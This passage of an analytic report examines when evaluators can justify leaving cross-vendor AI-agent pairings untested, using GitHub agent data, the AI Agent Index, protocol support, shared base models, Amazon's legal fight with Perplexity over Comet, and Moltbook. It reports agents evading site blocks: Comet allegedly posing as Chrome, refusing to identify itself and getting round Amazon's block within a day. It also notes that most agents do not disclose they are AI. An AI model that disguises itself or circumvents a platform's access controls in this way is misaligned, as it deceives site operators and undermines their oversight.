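He calls the result only suggestive. According to his written test plan, he decided before running the analysis that a ratio below 0.1 would support the idea that agents meet mainly through shared code. The ratio was 0.110, with an interval from 0.0645 to 0.233. He notes that the saved plan can't prove he set the threshold in advance, because the file was last modified after the analyses. The ratio also depends on what is counted, which is another form of the denominator problem. It rises to 0.616 if general automation accounts such as test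 bots are included, and drops to about 0.01 if each pair counts once for every file it shares.

The message count is also too low because the records list an agent's messages under the developer whose account it uses. Only Copilot and Devin have their own accounts, and the other three products wrote about 71% of the pull requests in the subset. An evaluator who searched for messages between Codex and Cursor could find none even if the two agents had exchanged many.

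Shared files are a better record of contact, but they overstate it in some cases and understate it in others. Subramanian and colleagues found that about a third of the pairs with a file in common shared only files such as documentation, configuration or lists of dependencies. Two agents that each add a line to a README file have hardly influenced each other. An agent can also pick up an error by calling a function in a file it never edits, and a count of shared files does not include this contact.

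Cross-vendor pairs seem to share files more often than same-vendor pairs do. Dividing Russo's 698 by Xu and colleagues' 2,896 gives about 24% for cross-vendor pairs, compared with about 7% for same-vendor pairs. Most same-vendor pairs come from a few very busy repositories, where there may be more places to work, so the difference doesn't show that rival products are drawn to the same files. Still, it means that evaluators should not assume that different vendors' agents keep to separate parts of a project when they overlap in time.

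No one knows how often a fault passes between two such changes. Russo tried to measure this by planting faults in twenty recorded pairs and replaying them. He could reconstruct seventeen, and none met the conditions for a valid trial. The basic difficulty was that a recorded change can't react to a fault the way a working agent would.

### What the records leave out

All of these counts share the limits of AIDev. The subset covers public projects with more than 100 stars, and Xu and colleagues warn that companies with stricter rules for their private code may show different patterns. The counts could overstate or understate how often agents from different vendors share a private repository, because a company might standardise on one vendor's agent or let every team choose its own.

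Xu and colleagues also raise a more worrying possibility, that the low cross-vendor rate partly reflects AIDev's use of a separate search for each product. If a search finds most of one product's pull requests and few of another's, it will miss most of the places where they overlap. Such gaps can be large. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a 2026 census of over 180 million repositories, found thirty times as many commits (saved sets of edits) by Claude Code once it added a search for the signatures that the product leaves in commit messages. This result doesn't directly apply to AIDev, which records pull requests. Still, the 459 pull requests by Claude Code seem like weak evidence that any of its pairings are rare.

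Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in the subset, so the 0.5% largely reflects how Codex users worked in the first half of 2025. In the thirteen repositories where Russo found contention most concentrated, one product wrote 95.9% of the changes.

Finally, the data record only products, but a pairing can also be between instances or underlying models. Two Codex pull requests may come from one instance or two. Two products from different vendors may run on the same model, and two pull requests from one product may come from different models. An evaluator who worries that agents built on the same model will make the same mistakes can't get the contact rate for such agents from these figures, because some of the 2,896 cross-vendor pairs may be same-model pairs and the public record doesn't show which.

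### Changes since July 2025

The AIDev subset is now more than a year old, and GitHub has since promoted the use of several vendors' agents on its platform. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites the company's announcement of a service called Agent HQ, advertised as "any agent, any way you work". The date on which repositories could first run other vendors' agents through GitHub itself is unconfirmed, so it can't serve as a cutoff for trusting the older counts. The 122 repositories also show that cross-vendor contact didn't depend on such a service. But evaluators should reconsider excluded pairings when a new integration like this one makes it easier to add a second vendor's agent.

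Newer datasets show a different mix of products. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses an expanded AIDev release that runs to October 2025 and includes a sixth product, Google Jules. Codex accounts for 49.6% of the pull requests in that release. In *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 391 Java repositories, the three largest products are much closer together, with 7,067 pull requests for Codex, 5,764 for Copilot and 5,387 for Claude Code. Some pull requests in that study carry signs of more than one product, up to 144 of the 18,375 judging by the totals. AIDev gives each pull request a single label, so it would not show two vendors' agents working on the same one.

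A more even mix creates more opportunities for contact between vendors, but it doesn't show that they meet more often. Yu and colleagues' repository counts for each product add up to 7,546, although there are only 6,673 different repositories. The extra 873 must come from repositories with several products. These make up between 2.6% of all repositories (about 175, if each had all six products) and 13.1% (873, if each had exactly two). The earlier figure of 8.3% is inside this range, so the share could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

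The clearest sign of growth is in code review, where some agents now review pull requests that other agents wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 45,269 pull requests that one product had written and another had reviewed. The number rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third, the last quarter they consider complete enough to compare. This is closer to direct contact than co-activity is, because the reviewing agent responds to the other agent's code. Their data don't show whether the agent that wrote the code then reads the review.

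Here, too, the percentage depends on the denominator. The 45,269 pull requests are 1.6% of all the agent pull requests they identified, but 18% of those that an AI product reviewed. The second percentage is far higher for some coding agents. Another product reviewed all but ten of Claude Code's 2,052 AI-reviewed pull requests and all 2,309 of Cursor's.

The ranking of pairings also differs between the two datasets. Copilot with Codex came third among the cross-vendor pairings in Xu and colleagues' count, with 369 co-active pairs, but it is by far the most common pairing in the review data, where Copilot reviewed Codex's work 18,114 times. The datasets differ too much in size to compare the raw numbers, but the rankings can still be compared. An evaluator who had looked only at overlapping pull requests might have put this pairing well down the list while it was becoming the most frequent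 one in code review.

By October 2026, many projects also had instruction files for more than one coding agent. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined 22,854 popular, active repositories and found that 2,388, about 10%, had both a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Claude Code, and an AGENTS.md file, which serves other agents. Having both files doesn't prove that a project uses several products, since a maintainer can add them just in case. But in 1,540 of these repositories, CLAUDE.md simply refers the agent to AGENTS.md, so any agent that edits AGENTS.md may change the instructions that other vendors' agents follow.

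None of this newer work repeats Xu and colleagues' count of cross-vendor pairs, so the 0.5% and 4.3% figures have not been updated. An update could use AIDev-2.7M, a much larger release cited in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026). Until someone does the calculation, an evaluator should present the old figures as mid-2025 rates rather than current ones.

The owner of a single repository can check now by listing the open pull requests, asking the developers which agents they used, and seeing which changes touch the same files. The arrival of a second vendor's agent would be a sensible time for a review, because about half of the AIDev repositories with two or more products had work from different vendors' agents open at the same time at some point.

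## Market presence, API exposure and protocol support in the 2025 AI Agent Index

Most agents don't work in public repositories, so outsiders can't count how often their work overlaps. A support agent inside a company's sales software, for example, leaves no public history. To exclude a pairing with such an agent, an evaluator has to rely mostly on what vendors publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index gathers this information for 30 products, including the size of the developer, the protocols each product supports and the models it runs on.

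### How the Index chose its products

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates, which they found by asking language models with web search for significant agents. They then applied three sets of criteria, judging each product as it stood on 31 December 2025.

The 2025 AI Agent Index includes only products that meet all of its agency and practicality criteria. The *agency* criteria exclude ordinary chatbots by requiring a product to carry out most of a task on its own, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, choose its own tools and handle vague instructions across related tasks. The *practicality* criteria require that the public can get the product, that people can use it without software engineering skills and that it can do general-purpose work.

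A product needs to meet only one of the *impact* criteria. It can qualify through public interest, with at least 10,000 searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 GitHub stars. It can also qualify if its developer is worth at least $1 billion, belongs to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, or has signed certain safety commitments.

Claude Code easily meets the Index's impact criteria, with 348,625 searches in its peak month, 50,700 GitHub stars and a developer valued at $183 billion. But if Anthropic released another agent that nobody used, that agent would still meet the criteria because of Anthropic's valuation. Inclusion in the Index therefore doesn't show that a product is widely used.

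### Agents missing from the list

A product left out of the Index isn't necessarily rare, either. One directory that Staufer and colleagues used to cross-check their candidates lists over 600 agents.

The gap is easiest to see for coding agents. Of the five products in the GitHub data discussed earlier, only Codex and Claude Code are among the AI Agent Index's 30. Staufer and colleagues considered Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot's agent but excluded them, Copilot's because it is a narrow coding tool. An evaluator who treated the Index as the whole population would keep only one of the ten cross-vendor pairings, Codex with Claude Code. They would omit the three most common pairings, which account for 2,252 of the 2,896 cross-vendor overlaps (78%) in the GitHub data.

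Other agents are missing because of the Index's rules on specialised and internal tools or its cut-off date. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, drew wide attention in early 2026, after the cut-off. Staufer and colleagues may also have missed a few. CX Today's *Over 2 Million People Are Using HubSpot’s Unofficial AI Agent Platform* describes a service called Agent.ai, which isn't among the candidates they name.

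A single entry can also stand for many agents. Thirteen of the 30 products are enterprise platforms, and customers use most of them to build their own agents. Staufer and colleagues also combined a company's ready-made agents and its agent-building tool into one entry when the two had similar uses. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, has one entry for its Breeze agents. According to CX Today, the company released 18 of these in beta at its 2025 conference and already had 15 others. Those 33 agents form 528 pairs, more than the 435 formed by all 30 products in the Index.

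### When low use makes contact unlikely

Suppose one product runs in 8,000 of 10,000 firms and another in only 50. If firms choose the two independently, about 40 will have both. That is only 0.4% of all firms, but it is 80% of the firms that use the rarer product, so its vendor should expect most customers to run both. Whether the pairing is rare enough to skip depends on whose deployments the exclusion covers, and as in the GitHub data, the evaluator has to decide that before calculating anything.

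Low use is a stronger reason to leave a pair untested when both products are rare. If each ran in 50 of the 10,000 firms and firms chose them independently, an average of 0.25 firms would run both, so most likely none would. The argument fails if both products target the same customers, since two niche agents for dental practices, for example, could share nearly all their users.

The Index doesn't contain the numbers needed for either calculation. It has a field for who uses each product, but the answers give types of customer rather than numbers. The *MiniMax Agent* entry, for example, lists "end users, team plan". Search volume can't replace these numbers because it measures interest rather than use.

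#### Regions and open weights

An evaluator might also argue that two products won't interact because their vendors sell them in different countries. This could be a good argument if both vendors enforce the restriction, but the Index records where each company is incorporated, not where it offers its product. American companies make 21 of the 30 products, Chinese companies make five, and companies incorporated in Germany, Norway and the Cayman Islands make the other four.

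A developer's country of incorporation is a poor guide to where its agent is available. MiniMax Agent's developer is a Shanghai company, but the agent is priced in US dollars and has ready-made connections to GitHub, Slack and Google Maps. A user could easily give it access to a repository where Claude Code also works. The Index doesn't show that anyone has done this, but the developer's location is not evidence that nobody has.

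Models can also reach users through other companies' products. Fortune (2025) reported a statement that Manus, an agent from the startup Butterfly Effect, used both Anthropic's Claude and fine-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A regional restriction on one vendor's own app would not have kept its model out of Manus.

Open weights make use even harder to track. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can build the model into their own products without sending requests to the developer's servers, so the developer's usage figures don't include this use. MiniMax has published the weights of M2, the model behind MiniMax Agent, but kept the agent platform closed. The number of people who use MiniMax Agent therefore doesn't show how many agents run on M2.

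### What protocol support can show

Twenty of the 30 products support MCP for connecting to tools, and six support A2A for connecting to other agents. Twelve of the 13 enterprise platforms support MCP, compared with eight of the 17 chat and browser products. All six products with A2A are enterprise platforms.

The 20 products that support MCP form 190 pairs, and the six that support A2A form 15. An evaluator who tested only the pairs in which both products support A2A would leave out 420 of the 435 possible pairs, including every pair with a chat or browser agent. That would exclude the pairing of Codex with Claude Code, although agents from different vendors already work on the same code.

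The MCP filter has a different weakness, which is that two products can both support MCP without being connected to each other. An agent's software runs a *client*, which connects to a *server* that offers data or tools, such as access to a calendar. Two agents can normally affect each other this way only if their servers give them access to the same data and at least one of the agents can change it.

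In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 listings from six marketplaces and found that about half were valid projects, including 8,060 servers. The rest included placeholders and abandoned prototypes. Of the 341 valid clients, 80.9% could connect to only one server.

Two agents probably have a higher chance of using the same server than the 1 in 8,060 that random selection would give, because people choose servers for the systems they already use. A software team that keeps its code on GitHub, for example, will probably connect every coding agent to GitHub. The study also gives each listed client equal weight, whether ten people use it or a million, so the 80.9% figure doesn't mean that most agents in use have only one connection.

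An evaluator should compare the data behind the MCP servers, not just the servers' names, and check which agent can write to it. MCP servers can run on a user's own machine, so two agents may use separate copies of a server and still edit the same repository. They may also reach the same customer database through different servers.

#### From a tool connection to an agent connection

A company can use an MCP server to offer its agent's services to other agents, so a protocol for tools can also connect agents to each other. HubSpot is moving in this direction. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze as working mainly with internal databases and company tools, which they call a "natural sandbox". That sounds like a good reason to exclude pairings between Breeze and outside agents.

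However, PPC Land reports that HubSpot already has an MCP server, live connectors to the four major AI platforms, and an API that supports thousands of other integrations. An outside assistant and a Breeze agent could therefore work from the same customer record without using A2A. In *Our Vision for Building an Open Ecosystem for the Agent Era*, HubSpot says it will soon let outside teams and agents use the work that Breeze agents do inside its software. An assistant could then call on that work directly. Before relying on the sandbox, an evaluator would have to find out which connectors a customer has turned on and what those connectors can change.

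#### Contact without a shared protocol

Agents can also interact when neither supports MCP or A2A. A browser agent can type into a web form, and another agent may later read what it typed. The website's owner may not be able to tell that an agent was involved. Only seven of the 30 products publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a site could use to recognise them, and six look like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

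ChatGPT Agent is the only product in the Index that cryptographically signs its web requests, which lets a site confirm where they came from. Most of the others are harder to recognise in a server log, so a log that shows no agents is weak evidence that none visited. The evidence is even weaker for agents that ignore a site's restrictions on automated access.

The protocol figures have their own limitation, because Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and didn't test the products. They found no public information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 fields. The gaps are most common in the categories on safety and on how agents interact with other systems, and evaluators need the latter to judge whether two agents are likely to interact. Staufer and colleagues contacted all the developers, but the developers filled few of the gaps and gave substantive comments on only four of the 30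 products.

### The same model in unrelated products

A developer can sell access to its model through an API, and other companies can build products on it. The model might be widely used even if few people have heard of the developer's own agent. Almost all the products in the Index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families.

For a rough estimate of how many pairings share a model family, suppose the five products from Chinese companies run on their developers' own models, and each of the other 25 uses just one of the three large families. Those 25 products form 300 pairs, and at least 92 of those pairs share a family. This minimum comes from the most even split, into nine, eight and eight products, which gives 36 + 28 + 28 pairs. Products that use several families would raise the number. Where customers can choose the model, the real number also depends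 on settings that outsiders cannot see.

#### HubSpot's support agent and Codex

HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* describes a Customer Agent that resolves support tickets. OpenAI's Codex writes software, and the Index puts the two agents in different categories. An evaluator working from product names and intended uses would probably give this pairing low priority for testing.

The entries on underlying models show that Breeze and Codex share a provider. Breeze selects its model automatically and supports only OpenAI models. Codex, OpenAI's own product, also runs on them. The two agents may still use different models, since HubSpot might choose a cheaper or older one for support tickets. The evaluator should therefore record a possible same-model pairing and ask HubSpot which version Breeze uses.

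Even if the agents run on the same model, they need a channel to interact, and a support ticket could be one. Suppose a customer reports a fault and the support agent writes a summary that blames the wrong feature. A developer gives the ticket to Codex, which changes that feature. An agent on a different model might have questioned the summary, or it might have made the same mistake. Evaluators could test this by giving tickets with known errors to both Codex and an agent on a different model.

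The shared model is mainly a reason to re-examine the *conditional harm*, since two agents with the same weakness may fail to catch each other's mistakes. It gives no information about the contact probability, which the evaluator would estimate by using the company's records to count how often developers pass support tickets to Codex.

A change to the model can also affect both products at once. Staufer and colleagues warn that dependence on a few models creates single points of failure, for example through outages or updates that make a model less safe. OpenAI would be affecting both agents without either agent affecting the other, so this isn't contact as defined here. But an evaluator who had excluded 50 pairings that use the model might have to review all 50 in the same week.

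Staufer and colleagues also see an advantage in this concentration, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models. That focus would help more with failures that come from the model alone than with the faulty ticket, where the result also depends on what Codex can change and whether anyone checks its work. They make a similar point when they call for evaluating agents with the tools they actually use.

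### Cursor's Composer 2 and an undisclosed base model

The HubSpot example works because the model's provider is public. However, when Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, its launch post did not say that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the origin after users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation.

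Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a developer found an internal identifier in a response from Cursor's API. It also reports that Moonshot described the use as authorised, and that a Cursor co-founder acknowledged the omission and said the company would be clearer about future models. Particle.news is an aggregator, so these details are less certain than Cursor's confirmation that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. If the account is right, an evaluator who had read only the launch post could not have known about Kimi.

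The omission could have led to an error in a list of pairings. The Index includes Moonshot's own agent, Kimi OK Computer. Before the disclosure, an evaluator would have assumed that Cursor with Composer 2 and a Kimi agent used unrelated models from different countries, when the models could have a common ancestor.

How much the shared base model matters is less clear. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that it accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, with Cursor's own training making up the rest. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) gives the quarter as a share of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Either way, Cursor changed the model a great deal. Its extra training may have removed some of Kimi's weaknesses and left others, and coding scores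 wouldn't show which. To find out, an evaluator would have to give both models the same faulty inputs and see whether they fail in the same way.

Cursor later became more open. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that the company published its training method for Composer 2 and used it again for Composer 2.5. Cursor started with Kimi's open weights, trained the model further on a large collection of code and then applied reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own agent software.

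Even with full disclosure, the name "Cursor" doesn't identify a model. The Decoder notes that in March 2026 the company also depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor and Claude Code could therefore run on the same model for one developer and on different models for a colleague who had chosen Composer 2.

An evaluator should therefore ask the vendor which base models a product uses and whether it will announce changes to them. If the vendor won't answer, the evaluator should treat the model as unknown and not list the pairing as one with different models just because the products have different brands.

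### How much changed in a year

The Index is an annual snapshot, and its editions are hard to use for measuring change because their inclusion rules differ. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. The next year's edition covered 30 because Staufer and colleagues narrowed the rules to study fewer products in more depth, not because the number of agents on the market had halved.

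Academic projects made up 18 of the 67 systems in the first edition. Fifty of the 67 specialised in software engineering or computer use, and the later rule against coding-only agents would exclude many of these. Casper and colleagues left out IBM's WatsonX because they judged it no more agentic than a version of ChatGPT, but the 2025 edition includes watsonx Orchestrate. The names differ, so this may be a different product rather than a change of judgement.

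The fields recorded for each product also changed. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that only nine carried over unaltered, while 16 were new. An evaluator can't compare the two lists to work out what percentage of agents disappear each year, or use that figure to set a review date.

Release dates give a better idea of the pace. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025 and MiniMax launched its agent platform that June, both after the first edition's 2024 cut-off. OpenAI's browser agent Operator also came out after the cut-off, but before Casper and colleagues published their paper in February 2025, so an evaluator who used the paper as a current list would have missed Operator even when the paper was new. Of the 30 products in the second edition, 24 came out or received a major update to their agent features during 2024 and 2025.

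New versions of existing products are easier to miss because they don't always get new entries. Casper and colleagues put different releases of a system under one entry, and did the same for systems that could run on different models. If a product replaced Claude with GPT, the number of entries would stay the same, but every same-model pairing that involved the product would change.

By October 2026, the second edition was nine months old. It is still a useful starting point, but an evaluator who cites it to exclude a pairing should check both products' current documentation, especially on their underlying models and the systems they can connect to. Staufer and colleagues archived the web sources they linked, so the evaluator can compare the old and new documentation to see whether the facts behind the exclusion have changed.

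## Shared platforms: Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and the agent network Moltbook

An evaluator may want to exclude a pairing because the platform where the two agents would meet bans one of them, but such bans can be hard to enforce. Amazon has its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, and forbids other companies' agents to shop on its site, yet it has been trying to keep Perplexity's agents out since 2024. The ban is therefore a weaker reason than it seems for not testing Alexa for Shopping with Comet, Perplexity's browser agent.

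Moltbook raises the opposite problem. It opened in early 2026 as a social network where agents with no previous connection could write to each other. An evaluator who listed every shared platform in December 2025 would have missed it.

### Amazon's attempts to keep Comet out

The dispute began before Comet existed. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon first contacted Perplexity on 19 November 2024 about a feature called Buy with Pro, which placed orders for subscribers through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms.

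In early August 2025, Amazon noticed Perplexity's agent Comet in its store. Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) writes in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Amazon asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then introduced a security measure to restrict Comet, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got around it. Kaba also accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. These are one side's allegations, made in a letter that threatened legal action.

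Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the complaint compared Comet's use of the store to a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and said users should be free to choose their own AI. In a statement in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, the company also said Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising.

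Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, against Perplexity on 9 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* adds that Perplexity had a week to appeal before it had to stay out of those accounts and destroy its copies of Amazon's data.

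Perplexity appealed, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction. Its decision depended on how Comet works, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes. When a user asks Comet to find a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions for navigating the page, and the browser carries them out. On the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

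The CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The court concluded that the user was the person accessing Amazon, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. They kept the ruling narrow and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

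Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

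Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that on 1 December 2026 a judge dismissed some of the claims in that complaint but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has made a final decision on whether Perplexity may send Comet to Amazon.

### Legal access and actual contact

The appeals court's ruling that Perplexity did not "access" Amazon was about who the visitor was in law. Comet still read Amazon's pages and chose where to click, and both companies took this for granted in their arguments. An evaluator who took the ruling to mean that Comet had no contact with anything on Amazon would be misreading it.

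The March injunction is also weak evidence that Comet stayed away. It was an order to stop, and courts can pause such orders during an appeal. An evaluator who cited it would need to know when it was in force and whether Comet's visits stopped then. After August, they would have had to reconsider any exclusion based on the injunction, even if Comet's behaviour hadn't changed.

A ban may even be a sign of contact, because companies don't usually send legal letters about agents that have never visited their sites. Amazon sent its letter after it had found Comet in its store.

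### From a ban to a contact probability

A ban prevents contact only if the platform can recognise the agent, block it and keep blocking it after the developer changes the software. Amazon had trouble with all three. Browsers normally send a *user-agent string*, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a site. Ropes & Gray note that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon identify the assistant. The requests also came from the customer's own browser, so Amazon could not identify the assistant by its network address either. Amazon evidently had some other way to detect Comet in August 2025, but if Kaba's account is right, the resulting block lasted less than a day.

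Comet isn't unusual in this respect. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their Index do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

A platform could measure how well it recognises an agent by making test visits with that agent. Suppose its staff use Comet to visit the store 200 times and the detection system flags 180 of the visits, or 90%. If the system also flags 9,000 real visits that month, there were probably about 10,000 real Comet visits, of which the system missed about 1,000. This assumes that the staff's visits resemble real ones and that the system rarely flags humans by mistake.

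Now suppose the developer releases a new version and the detection rate drops to 30%, so the system flags only 3,000 of the same 10,000 visits. The platform's records would show a two-thirds fall in visits by agents, and an evaluator might take this as proof that the ban was working. Without a detection rate for the current version, the evaluator can't tell whether a low count of flagged visits means that few agents came or that the platform missed most of them.

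A site can also use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated visitors should avoid. This is weaker than a block, because the file doesn't stop software from loading them. The file also dates from a time when automated visitors were mostly programs that collected pages for search engines. A developer who regards a browser agent as the user's own tool, as the Ninth Circuit did for one statute, may see no reason to follow a file meant for robots. An evaluator therefore needs evidence that the particular agent obeys robots.txt before using it to support an exclusion.

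#### Muse and the first twelve days

Amazon already had a rule against outside agents when Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and book appointments, on 8 September 2026. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse was the top free app in Apple's US App Store within a week. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service.

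Muse, the most downloaded free app in the country, could apparently visit Amazon's store for up to twelve days even though Amazon's terms banned it. An evaluator who had read only those terms would have excluded Muse from the first day. The block seems to have worked at least partly, since Muse users started seeing pop-ups saying the agent was unauthorised, even though Amazon says Muse does not identify itself.

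The amount of contact in those twelve days is unclear. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) says that consumers mostly used such agents to research products and seldom let them buy anything. An agent that only reads pages can still pick up misleading text another agent wrote, but it leaves less behind for other agents to read.

The ban may not be permanent, either. Amazon's chief executive said in April that the company was talking to the developers of shopping agents to find an arrangement that worked for everyone. A deal with any developer would end the ban for its agent, so an evaluator should then review the decision to leave that agent's pairings untested.

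#### The other agent in the pairing

Amazon's ban applies to an agent and a website, not to a pair of agents as an exclusion does. Comet could visit Amazon every day without affecting Alexa for Shopping. The two interact only if something one does reaches the other. One possible channel is the customer's history. Kaba writes that Amazon's store uses each customer's browsing and purchases to help them find products. If Alexa for Shopping uses the same records, a week of Comet comparing pushchairs could change what Alexa recommends.

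The two companies' agents could also meet on other retailers' sites. Amazon has a feature that shops on those sites, and Digital Trends reports that Amazon says the feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Comet can visit the same sites. Even if Amazon enforced its ban perfectly, the ban would keep Comet out of only Amazon's own store.

According to Meta, a monitoring agent called Sentinel has to approve anything that Muse sends online. The two agents therefore interact by design whenever Muse sends something, whether or not Amazon lets them in. An evaluator who focused on which stores Muse can enter might overlook this pairing.

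### Moltbook's accounts and what they posted

Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum with posts, comments and votes. Its designers meant for agents to post and vote while humans watched. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) explains that agents use the site through its API.

The forum grew quickly. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts 290,251 posts from 38,830 accounts and 1,836,711 comments from 18,285 accounts between the forum's launch and 8 February 2026, excluding posts that accounts had repeated more than 1,000 times. Even if Moltbook had opened on 1 January, this would average over 7,400 posts and 47,000 comments a day.

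These are counts of accounts, not verified agents. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examines a smaller archive with 14,490 accounts and states that autonomous agents wrote everything in it. *Let There Be Claws* is more cautious and describes the checks on whether a human or an agent ran an account as weak or absent. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed Moltbook database and millions of API keys, the codes that let software act for an account. The Wiz report calls Moltbook a network that "any human can control". Anyone with an account's key can post under its name, so a person may have written a post that comes from a genuine agent's account.

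The caution seems better founded, and it affects any estimate of contact between agents. If 70% of the accounts were agents, to take an illustrative figure, only 49% of the pairs of accounts would consist of two agents (0.7 × 0.7). One person could also run several accounts, so an apparent conversation between strangers could be one owner's software replying to itself. The published totals are consistent with anything from a handful of verified agents on Moltbook to nearly all of the accounts.

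The underlying models are no easier to identify. The archive in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* stores each account's name, a free-text description, its score, its followers and the dates of its first and last activity, but it has no field for the model. Owners can name the model in the description, but they don't have to, and what they write may be false or out of date. Even knowing that an account ran OpenClaw wouldn't reveal the model if its owner could choose between several.

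*Form Without Function* cites a Reuters report of 10 March 2026 that Meta had acquired Moltbook. The February measurements were therefore taken under the previous owner, and may be of little use for judging who could join later or how Meta checked accounts.

### Which exclusions from December 2025 would have failed?

An evaluator in December 2025 might have decided not to test two personal assistants together because they worked for different people and had no service in common. That reason would no longer have applied once both owners gave their assistants Moltbook accounts. The evaluator would not have overlooked anything, since Moltbook did not yet exist, but anyone can create a shared medium for agents with internet access by opening a website.

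Excluding a pairing for lack of A2A support would have failed in the same way. An agent can use Moltbook's API if it can send requests to a website, and most general-purpose agents can do that.

Some exclusions would still have been justified despite Moltbook. The hospital's invoice agent, with its approved list of services, could not have joined unless an administrator added Moltbook to the list. An evaluator who had claimed only that two particular assistants would probably never exchange a message would also have been right. The 38,830 accounts that posted form about 754 million pairs, and the 1.8 million comments could have connected at most about 0.24% of them. The real share must be lower because many comments are between accounts that had already interacted.

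The same data can therefore support excluding a pair of individual assistants and refute the case for excluding a pair of products. Two named assistants were unlikely to exchange comments, but some assistants owned by strangers almost certainly did, unless nearly all of the accounts were human. An evaluator who excludes a pair of products makes a claim about all their copies, so contact between any of those copies is relevant. A rate of 0.24% would be low for a single pair of assistants, but for two products with thousands of copies each on the site, it would mean thousands of contacts.

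Without records of which model each agent used, an evaluator who had left the pairing of Claude and GPT untested could not have found out whether agents using the two models had interacted on Moltbook.

An evaluator who rechecked every recorded exclusion in February would still have missed OpenClaw, the agent most closely associated with the new platform. A list of products from December 2025 would probably have left it out, as the Index did, so nobody would have written an exclusion for it. The evaluator would also have needed to update the list of agents.

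### When a post counts as contact

A post affects another agent only if that agent reads it and then acts differently. Moltbook's public data show who posted and who replied, but not who read each post.

Much of the activity appears to have been one-sided. Since 38,830 accounts posted and only 18,285 commented, at least 20,545 of the posters (53%) never commented. About 19% of posts received no comments. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that a few accounts initiated many interactions while attention was concentrated on other accounts, with the top 10% of accounts receiving nearly half of all incoming interactions.

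The measured amount of interaction also depends heavily on the dataset. The larger one has 6.3 comments per post, while the archive in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* has 39,026 posts and only 5,712 comments, or about one comment for every seven posts. This may be because the two cover different sets of posts, or because a snapshot taken soon after a post appears misses later replies. An evaluator with only the smaller archive could have concluded that agents on Moltbook hardly ever responded to each other.

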